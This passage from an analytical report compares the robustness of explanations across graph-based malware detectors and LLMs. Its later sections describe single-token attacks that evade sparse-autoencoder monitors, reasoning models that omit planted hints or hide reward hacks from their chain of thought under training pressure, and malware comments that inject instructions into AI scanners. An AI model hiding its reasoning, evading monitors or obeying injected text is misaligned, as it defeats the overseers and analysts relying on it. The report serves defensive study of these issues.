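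| Third-strongest rival | 18 | 25 | 26 |

Three rival edges would have to overtake the third-strongest marked edge to push three marked edges out. Seven edits can't do this, but eight might, so the certificate covers seven edits. The verdict alone would be safe against 14.

The proof assumes that the attacker cannot delete the marked edges, a restriction that matters for malware and also applies in the two-edge attack. Li and colleagues exclude such deletions because they would be easy to notice, but the guarantee also depends on excluding them. In the example, five deletions would remove the whole explanation.

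### What the certificate guarantees in practice

Li and colleagues tested XGNNCert on three artificial datasets with planted patterns and two collections of molecules. In the table, explanation accuracy is the share of marked edges that belong to the known answer when there is no attack. The last two columns show how much of the explanation the two-edge attack changed.

| Pattern to find | Accuracy of PGExplainer alone | Accuracy with XGNNCert | Change under attack, V-InfoR | Change under attack, XGNNCert |
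|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 0.740 | 0.725 | 48% | 7% |
| Diamond | 0.745 | 0.729 | 73% | 0% |
| Wheel | 0.629 | 0.571 | 65% | 4% |
| Benzene ring | 0.552 | 0.468 | 84% | 1% |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 0.531 | 0.373 | 63% | 1% |

XGNNCert's explanations barely changed under attack. But Li and colleagues don't describe adapting the attack to the voting scheme, so this result may overstate their stability. The certificate is better evidence because it covers every permitted edit.

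They also conclude that XGNNCert maintains explanation accuracy. That is fair for the house and the diamond, but explanation accuracy fell by 15% and 30% on the two collections of real molecules. Using 50 groups instead of 70 reduced these losses, but with fewer groups the certificate generally covers fewer edits. The GNN's own accuracy also fell by 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points, which could be a serious problem for a vendor that tries to keep false alarms to one in a thousand.

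On the house dataset, XGNNCert guarantees that at least two of five explanatory edges stay in the explanation after an average of 6.2 arbitrary edits. (The paper's list of datasets gives the house six edges.) That is a lot of edits for graphs with only about 16 edges, but keeping two of five edges is a weak guarantee, because two random sets of five edges from 16 would share 1.6 on average.

The proof compares the explanation after the edit with the one before it, so the two surviving edges are correct only if the first explanation was correct. Li and colleagues, however, describe these edges as part of the true answer.

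### Stability at the expense of the graph

The stability on the house graphs also has an odd source, since more than three-quarters of the votes don't depend on the graph's actual edges. With 16 edges spread over 70 groups, at least 54 groups are empty. The hybrid graphs for those groups contain only pieces of the complete graph, and would be the same however the nodes were connected. The actual edges affect at most 16 votes, and matter again at the end, when XGNNCert discards any edge that isn't in the graph.

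This may be a large part of why edits have so little effect. It also suggests that the GNN gets much of its information from the nodes' own features, which appear in every hybrid graph.

Such an explanation can be faithful only to the voting detector, not to the vendor's original GNN. Li and colleagues had to train the GNN on hybrid graphs as well as ordinary ones, because otherwise it could misclassify 35% to 65% of the hybrid graphs when there were 30 groups. They measure explanation accuracy and stability but not fidelity, so nobody knows how well the votes reflect what even the voting detector relies on.

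The certificate protects a wrong explanation as strongly as a right one, so an analyst can be misled by the same explanation before and after an attack. On the fluoride and carbonyl data, 63% of the edges that XGNNCert marked were not in the known correct explanation, and an attacker would have had great difficulty removing them from XGNNCert's explanation.

### Would it work on programs?

The proof assumes that the attacker can't add nodes, but a malware author can add functions. In a program with 10,000 functions, adding one creates 10,000 new possible edges, or about 143 in each of the 70 groups. This would change every hybrid graph and could change every vote, so the certificate no longer covers the program after even one function is added.

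An attacker can also get around this defence by renumbering the functions, because the hash uses node numbers and a different numbering sorts the same edges into different groups. If a detector numbers functions by their position in the file, a malware author can change the numbering by moving one function, without changing any calls. Li and colleagues tried five random node orderings for the molecules and found that average explanation accuracy hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.007 for benzene and 0.037 for fluoride and carbonyl. But explanations for individual molecules could still have changed a lot. Li and colleagues leave a version that doesn't depend on node order to future work.

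Some certificates for predictions allow for added nodes. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) covers attackers who inject nodes into the training data, each with any number of edges. Similar certificates might be possible for explanations, but the newest work, such as *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), is still about predictions. According to the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), certified defences generally cover only restricted attacks and modest attack budgets.

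Program size is a problem even if the functions stay fixed. With 70 voters, no certificate can cover more than 35 edits, because changing 35 votes can cancel even a unanimous lead. The largest control flow graph in *CFGExplainer* would need at least 560 voters to cover 280 edits, the number that would match the scale of the molecule attack.

The extra memory grows as $pT|V|^2$, where $|V|$ is the number of nodes. For 10,000 nodes, $p = 0.3$ and $T = 70$, that is 2.1 billion node numbers, two for each of about a billion edges. At eight bytes per number, one program would take about 17 gigabytes. A vendor could save memory by processing the hybrid graphs one at a time, but would still have to run the detector and the explainer on all of them.

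A more basic difficulty is that those hybrid graphs would look almost nothing like the program's original graph. In the house dataset, about 18% of all possible edges exist, so a random selection of possible edges still looks a little like the original graph. In that largest control flow graph, with about 7,350 blocks, only one possible edge in 2,000 exists. Each hybrid graph would have about 190 edges from its own group of real edges and eight million from the complete graph. A detector seems very unlikely to recognise malware in such a graph, though nobody seems to have tried. XGNNCert is an advance for small graphs, but it would need a different way of building the graphs it votes over before it could protect explanations of programs.

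### Using several explainers

A vendor could instead combine explainers, as RankFusion does. RankFusion has been tested only against random removals, not against an attacker who knows which explainers it merges. XGNNCert's guarantee comes from giving each voter different edges. Separate explainers normally all receive the same edited graph, so one edit can mislead several of them at once, as the two-edge attack did. No one has tested on graphs whether merging explainers makes it harder to plant a particular false explanation.

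### Models that explain themselves

Another option is to do without a separate explainer. A self-explaining GNN has two parts, an extractor that selects a subgraph and a classifier that makes the prediction from it:

$$f(G) = g(e(G))$$

*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* shows that an explanation can be unfaithful even when the classifier $g$ receives only the subgraph that the extractor $e$ selects. Suppose each graph contains many red and blue nodes, one green node and one violet node, and the label depends on whether red or blue is more common. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the green node for one label and the violet node for the other. The classifier can then predict every label correctly from the colour of the selected node, but the explanation never includes the red and blue nodes that determined the prediction.

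In a malware detector, the extractor could likewise take two routines that occur in every program and mark one in malicious programs and the other in harmless ones. The explanations might be very stable, but an analyst would learn nothing from them.

The researchers deliberately trained three self-explaining models on four datasets to give planted explanations. In 11 of the 12 model-dataset combinations, the models' explanations matched the planted ones with an F1 score of at least 92%. Accuracy usually stayed about the same. For GSAT on MUTAG, it fell from 80.6% to 79.6%.

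The usual fidelity tests were poor at catching the deception. For that GSAT model, removing the marked part exposed 5% of the planted explanations as unfaithful, and keeping only the marked part exposed 21%. A new test exposed 94% by keeping the marked part, adding back various selections of the rest and checking whether the prediction ever changed. This test may also reject some faithful explanations, because the partial graphs can be unlike anything in the training data. The researchers accept this in exchange for missing fewer deceptions.

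Planting such explanations requires control of the training, which an ordinary malware author doesn't have. But similar explanations also appeared after normal training. On MUTAG, the new test rejected 65% of GSAT's explanations and 75% of those from another model, SMGNN. These often marked single atoms instead of meaningful chemical groups. The problem was much rarer on images of handwritten digits, where the test rejected only 2% of GSAT's explanations.

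*How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) found that several self-explainable designs failed to guarantee faithfulness, and that their faithfulness varied widely between datasets. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) traced some counter-intuitive explanations to the training goal, which favours any subgraph that lets the model reproduce its prediction.

There is less evidence about attackers who edit the input. *Towards Self-Explainable Graph Neural Network* (2021) introduced an early design that was over 10% more accurate than a standard GNN when an attacker could change 25% of the edges, but this test did not measure whether its explanations stayed the same. GSAT is again the most informative case because the two-edge experiments on MUTAG included it, and 70% of its explanation changed. Li and colleagues seem to have used GSAT to explain an already trained GNN, so the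 explanations of a fully self-explaining version might change less. Still, GSAT's extractor is a neural network that takes the attacker's graph as input, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to be harder to fool than PGExplainer.

### Limiting who sees the explanations

To carry out the two-edge attack, an attacker needs to know which edges the explainer marked. Li and colleagues considered a service that accepts graphs from users and returns explanations. A malware vendor can withhold explanations from people who only submit files.

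Restricting access seems worth doing in any case. *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (2025) warns that explanations can help an attacker copy a GNN, and someone with a good copy could test edits on it in private. But restricting access only makes a harmful edit harder to find, without making the explanation any more stable.

An attacker can also run an explainer on a substitute detector, as Warnecke and colleagues did for two security classifiers, neither of them graph-based. Nobody appears to have measured how well explanation attacks on GNNs work when the attacker sees no explanations, so it is unknown how much keeping explanations secret helps.

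### Proving that the verdict is safe

Exact verification can determine whether any permitted edit changes a GNN's prediction. In *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025) write the GNN's calculations and the permitted edits as a system of constraints. They then use a solver to search for an edited graph in which another label scores at least as high as the original one. Any such graph is a working attack. If none exists, no attacker limited to the permitted edits can change the prediction, even with full knowledge of the GNN.

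To save time, the tool GNNev starts with only the last layer of the GNN and a rough range for that layer's input values. If the constraints already have no solution, the proof is finished. Otherwise, GNNev adds the previous layer and tries again.

Liu and colleagues tested GNNev on a smaller version of MUTAG, with 188 molecules of about 18 atoms each. When the attacker could delete one edge, GNNev settled all 188 cases but found only six molecules whose prediction was safe. With ten deletions, it settled 136 cases within the five-minute limit per molecule, and none of those were safe. For a set of 600 proteins with about 33 nodes each, it settled every case for one deletion but only 152 for five. The time needed grows quickly with the number of edges an attacker may change, so GNNev is still far from able to handle programs with thousands of nodes.

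Verification also addresses a different threat, since proving that the verdict can't change doesn't stop an attacker from changing the explanation. *Generating Robust Counterfactual Witnesses for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) comes closer to what an analyst needs. Its method looks for a part of the graph that explains a prediction and remains a valid explanation after an attacker adds or removes up to $k$ edges. XGNNCert guarantees that much of the explanation will stay the same, whereas this method requires the explanation to remain valid for the model. That seems the better goal, but the method is for models that classify single nodes, and in the hardest cases even checking such an explanation is co-NP-hard, so no efficient general way to do it is known.

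## How do general-purpose AI models differ?

Certificates and exact verification suit small graphs, where a defender can list every permitted edit and has one verdict to protect. A large language model (LLM), a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, is much harder to verify because its input can be anything someone types or pastes and its output may be an essay instead of a score.

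People can look at two kinds of explanation for an LLM's answer. One comes from a separate tool that translates the numbers inside the model into labelled features. Like GNNExplainer, this tool is added after training and can be wrong about the model. The other is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which the model produces itself, as a self-explaining GNN does.

### Features read from activations

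An LLM splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the network then produces a long list of numbers for every token, called its hidden state or activations. A person can rarely make sense of these numbers directly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, give the two steps (they are a different group from the one that attacked graph explainers):

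$$z = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state and $z$ holds the strength of each feature. The function $\phi$ sets most of the strengths to zero, so only a few features are active at once. The second step rebuilds the hidden state from the active features, and training pushes the rebuilt version $\hat{h}$ close to the original. Each feature then gets a label in ordinary language, based on the texts that activate it.

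Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and an email about a late invoice produces $h = (3.0,\ 1.1)$. Changing one word of the email moves the hidden state to $(3.0,\ 0.9)$. The SAE has three features and replaces negative values with zero.

| Feature | Rule | Strength before | Strength after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | $h_1 - 1$ | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Urgency | $h_2 - 1$ | 0.1 | 0 |
| Complaint | $h_1 - h_2 - 2$ | 0 | 0.1 |

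One of the two active features has changed, although the hidden state has hardly moved. Explainers that mark the top $k$ edges have the same weakness.

### What one token can do

Li, Srinivas and colleagues asked whether the writer of a prompt could control which SAE features it activates. This matters if a company uses SAE features to monitor its model, for example by raising an alert whenever a feature for harmful requests becomes active. Their attacker has white-box access to the model and the SAE, and may replace or append a single token.

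They tested three open models, Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B, on four collections of short texts. For each combination of model, SAE and collection, they chose 200 pairs of unrelated texts, such as a harmful instruction and a harmless one. Before editing, the two texts in a pair shared less than 30% of their most active features (35% for the smallest model). One version of the attack edited a text to remove as many of its original features as possible, and another edited it to give it the features of the unrelated text.

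Both versions of the attack worked. One token reduced the overlap with the original features to roughly 20–30% and could nearly double the overlap with the unrelated text. These figures are averages over every position in the text, so they don't depend on finding one weak spot. When aimed at single features, the attack could switch more than 60% of the selected ones, and about 90% when the goal was to turn an active feature off. It consistently failed to turn on the features that were initially least active, probably because many of them never activate for any input.

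Ordinary rewording also changes the features. Li, Srinivas and colleagues had another LLM write 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. On average, 66% to 73% of the most active features stayed the same, depending on the model and SAE. So a harmless edit changed about 30% of the explanation, compared with 70% to 80% for a deliberate one. Random edits to molecules also had a large effect, and the two-edge attack had a clearly larger one.

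The contrast is much sharper for single features. The synonyms didn't switch any of the selected features on or off, but the attack turned off about 90% of them. A monitor that watches one feature could therefore seem reliable in everyday tests and still fail against someone trying to evade it.

### Did the features change because the meaning did?

Li, Srinivas and colleagues assume that editing one token changes a text's meaning only slightly. But the attack could substitute any token, not just a synonym, and some of the texts were only five to ten tokens long. For example, "the bank approved the loan" and "the bank refused the loan" differ by one word. If an edit changed what a text was about, its features should have changed too.

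They checked this with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to detect one concept from the hidden state. In the email example, a probe for payments could test whether the first number is above 2. The study's probes were trained to detect harmful requests, business news, positive sentiment, and art or the humanities, and were at least 90% accurate on the original texts. After the attack, the share of texts in which the probes missed the concept rose by between 0 and 4.5 percentage points. The probes could therefore still detect the concept in nearly all cases, even though most of the SAE's top features had changed.

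Probes are a better check than the unchanged label in the graph attacks, because they reveal more about a model's internal state. But each probe covers one broad concept, while one of the SAEs had about 131,000 features. The SAE computes its features only from the hidden state, so the hidden state must have changed in some way. The probes rule out the explanation that the text stopped being, for example, a harmful request, but the SAE's features may have correctly reflected changes in narrower concepts.

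The overlap score may also exaggerate the damage, because it counts a barely active feature as heavily as a dominant one. When the email loses "urgency", which had a strength of 0.1, the score falls as much as it would if the email lost "payments". The results for single features don't depend on the overlap score, so they are stronger evidence that an attacker can mislead someone who relies on an SAE.

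Li, Srinivas and colleagues conclude that SAE features might be ill-suited to monitoring unless the unreliable ones can be removed, but they don't reject SAEs in general. The attack requires white-box access, which limits the threat from ordinary users of a commercial model. However, they found that edits made for one model still had some effect on others, though much less.

### Newer tests of SAE features

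*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looked at less hostile changes. It measured how far features shifted in 27 ready-made SAEs when 1,000 prompts were altered in six ways. Some alterations were local, such as changes to punctuation or single words. Others left the request alone but added irrelevant context around it or put it in a different format. For every prompt, these changes to the surroundings shifted the features more on average than the local edits did.

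Features change when the text around a request changes. This is awkward for anyone who uses an SAE as a monitor, because the person who writes a prompt also chooses that text, though the change is reasonable, since the model is processing a different text. The strength of the alteration predicted the size of the shift better for punctuation (a rank correlation of 0.95) than for a change of format (0.50).

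Better training may reduce this brittleness. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, attribute some of it to words that often occur together, which can cause a specific feature in an SAE to absorb a general one. They randomly replaced tokens during training to break up these associations, and the resulting features were more robust and worked better on unfamiliar kinds of text. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) also proposes repairs, for SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active. However, robustness to unfamiliar text differs from robustness to someone choosing tokens to mislead, and V-InfoR showed that the two can differ greatly for graphs.

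Even with a perfectly stable SAE, an active feature shows only that the hidden state contains information about a concept, not whether the model used that information in its answer. To find out, researchers need something like a $\text{Fid}_+$ test, in which they suppress the feature and see whether the answer changes.

### The model's written reasoning

Many LLMs write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Developers train "reasoning models" to do this at length. The steps seem to explain the answer in plain language, and an analyst can read them without any extra tool.

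These steps also influence the answer, because the model produces each new word from the text so far, including its own reasoning. GNNExplainer's edge mask, by contrast, does not influence the malware detector's verdict. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) shows that inserting a thought into a model's reasoning reliably changed its answers, but the models seldom referred to the thought afterwards. DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese reasoning model, disclosed the inserted thought 5.1% of the time when it was extreme and 35.3% of the time when it was plausible.

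So the written reasoning matters to the answer, but something else may matter as well without appearing in it. A common way to test for this is to plant a hint. A researcher first asks a multiple-choice question and records the model's answer, perhaps C. The researcher then asks it again with a note that an expert believes the answer is B. If the model now answers B, the note presumably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the note. The faithfulness rate is

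$$\frac{\text{answers changed by the hint, with the hint acknowledged}}{\text{answers changed by the hint}}$$

If hints change 40 answers and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in ten of those cases, the rate is 25%.

The hint test is cleaner than planting a house in a graph, because a GNN may not use the whole house. The hint test counts only cases in which the answer changed to the hinted option, so there is direct evidence that the hint had an effect. But it can detect only one omission, so a chain of thought that mentions the hint could still be misleading about everything else.

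### How often do models mention the hint?

Chen and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of hint. According to the summary of their results in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025, acknowledged the hints that changed their answers 25% and 39% of the time, respectively. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so a long, careful-looking explanation did not indicate honesty.

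Young repeated the experiment with 498 questions and twelve open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it had almost no relationship with the number of parameters active in a model.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, nearly twice its rate in the earlier study. Young suggests the difference arose because his hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and his criterion for an acknowledgement was broader. Because two tests of nominally the same model differed this much, neither figure should be treated as a fixed property of the model.

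The scoring method also matters a great deal. Young's main scorer was another LLM, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. His second method counted any keyword match as an acknowledgement and passed the remaining cases to three other LLMs.

| Kind of hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, main scorer | Acknowledged, keywords first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
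| An expert believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data attached to the question | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key improperly | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ by 43 percentage points for the expert's opinion. A likely reason is that a model's explanation can mention that an expert favours B, then give an independent-looking argument for B, without stating that the expert's view determined the answer. A keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a judge who looks for dependence may not. The mention alone is useful to someone trying to catch a bad influence, because it shows them where to look, but it may not be enough for someone who wants to know why the model chose B.

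Young also asked each question only once without a hint. If a model would have switched to B on a second run without the hint, the test wrongly counts the switch as an unacknowledged influence. He used settings that make answers as repeatable as possible, so the error is probably small. It would matter most for the first row of the table, where the hint changed only 11% of the answers.

People who read only the final answer are much less likely to see the hint mentioned. Using keywords, Young found a mention of it in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young thinks the models suppress the acknowledgement, but his prompt told them to select exactly one answer. That instruction gives a model little reason to mention what influenced it, so the gap might narrow if the prompt asked for an explanation.

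*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests models on ordinary questions, without planted hints, and still finds unfaithful explanations. One sign of unfaithfulness is giving the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and supporting it with a different argument each time. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

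### Pressure from training

In all of these tests, someone changed the input or the reasoning, but training can also make written reasoning less faithful without an adversary. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking reached the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended.

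Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run in which the share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The run did not form part of any production model, so these figures don't measure Gemini 4 Argon itself.

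If the 26% rise reflects an equal rise in the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The model mentioned about 89 of the first 100 in its chain of thought and about 80 of the later 126, so silent hacks roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46. Someone who tracked the problem by counting suspicious words would have seen a 61% fall and concluded that the model was improving, when it was hacking more. Someone who read each chain of thought would still have found most of the hacks mentioned.

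For comparison, Google had a similar run without the penalty on the reasoning, and in that run the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore the likely cause of this result, although one small pair of runs is too little to tell how large the effect would be elsewhere.

Of the three ways an explanation can change, this is closest to explainer error, because the model kept taking shortcuts while its explanations increasingly left them out. A malware detector with a post-hoc explainer such as GNNExplainer is less exposed to this problem. Training the detector doesn't train the explainer, so a penalty on the detector's mistakes can't train the explainer to omit them. With a chain of thought or a self-explaining GNN, the same network takes the shortcut and produces the explanation, so whatever changes one can change the other.

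OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that chains of thought will become a weaker check as models become more capable. The researchers tracked how well models can reason without writing anything down and how far models can control what they write. Better pretraining and some changes of architecture improved the first ability, and reinforcement learning could increase the second. The researchers acknowledge that both are imperfect measures of how easily a person can monitor a model.

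### Malware with a message for the AI analyst

Security teams now also use LLMs to analyse malware. Software extracts text from a suspicious file and passes it to an LLM, which may classify the file or answer an analyst's question about what a function does. An analyst examining the photo viewer could ask what `encrypt_file` does and get a paragraph instead of a list of edges.

Attackers can manipulate an LLM in a way that mostly does not work on a graph-based detector. A comment in a script has no effect when the script runs and does not appear in its control flow graph. But an LLM processes the comment along with the analyst's question, and may treat it as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

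*GuardBreaker*, published by the security company ESET in September 2026, describes an attack on a target in Ukraine. A Russia-aligned group had put a comment in a script, meant to make an AI scanner refuse the task before it reached the malicious code. ESET takes this as a sign that the group expected its target to use AI in its defences. It also points to similar content in malicious packages of shared code.

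Writing a month later for Talos, Cisco's security research group, Fetterman traces such content through four malware families and 84 samples, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. One comment from an early script appeared word for word in nine others from at least four separate actors. Copying a comment takes no technical skill, so its spread is better evidence that the method is easy to use than that it works well.

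The most effective technique steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of Talos's test runs, which shows that the threat is real for some set-ups. Neither these tests nor the script from Ukraine establishes that a named security product has missed malware in real use. The script is evidence of what its authors intended.

*PhantomCall* needed repeated access to a detector's scores and a search for working edits, but a comment requires neither. An attacker can add one to every file and lose little if it fails, although the comment may reveal that the file is malicious. Fetterman points out that the text must be readable for the LLM to process it, so defenders can always find it. A filter still has to recognise new wording.

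Fetterman advises building these systems so that they always treat text inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. The goal is clearly right, but ESET describes the lack of a dependable boundary between evidence and instructions as an architectural weakness in today's LLMs. A vendor can reduce the risk by limiting what text reaches the model and by basing the verdict partly on other tools, but cannot eliminate it.

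ESET and Fetterman give the fullest descriptions of two attempts, the script from Ukraine and the early script with the much-copied comment. Both were meant to stop the analysis or obtain a harmless verdict, so they are closer to evasion than to an explanation attack. An attacker might instead leave the verdict alone and try to influence the LLM's account of what the program does, perhaps by making `encrypt_file` appear to make backups. Because the same model produces the verdict and the account, one piece of text could also affect both, as in a joint attack.

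An analyst can't count on the LLM to reveal that this has happened. In Young's experiment, models that changed their answers because of data attached to a question left this out of their reasoning about 30% of the time, by the main scorer's count. The experiment used multiple-choice questions, which are very different from malware analysis, and a model trained for security work might do better. Researchers could easily adapt the experiment by giving an LLM the same program with and without an added comment, identifying the cases where its verdict changed, and counting how often its explanation mentions the comment.

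As with a graph-based detector, the analyst can still run the program in a sandbox, where a comment won't change the result. Researchers can't check a chain of thought as directly. They can rerun a question without the hint or compare the reasoning with the model's actions, but they have to suspect a particular influence before they can test for it.

| Setting | Who applies the pressure | What can be edited | What must be preserved | Independent check |
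|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-based malware detector with an explainer | Malware author | The program, and through it the graph | The malicious behaviour, and the verdict if only the explanation is the target | Read the rest of the program or run it in a sandbox |
| SAE features of an LLM | Whoever writes the prompt | The text; one token in the main attack | The meaning of the text | Probes on the same activations, or suppressing a feature and rerunning the model |
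| Written reasoning, with a planted hint | Researcher in the tests; potentially anyone who supplies text | The prompt | The question itself | Ask again without the hint |
| Written reasoning, under training | The training process, with no adversary needed | The model's parameters | A high score in training | Compare the reasoning with the solutions, and with a run without the pressure |
| LLM that analyses malware | Malware author | The program and any text in the file | The malicious behaviour, which a comment leaves untouched | Search for text aimed at AI tools, or run the program in a sandbox |
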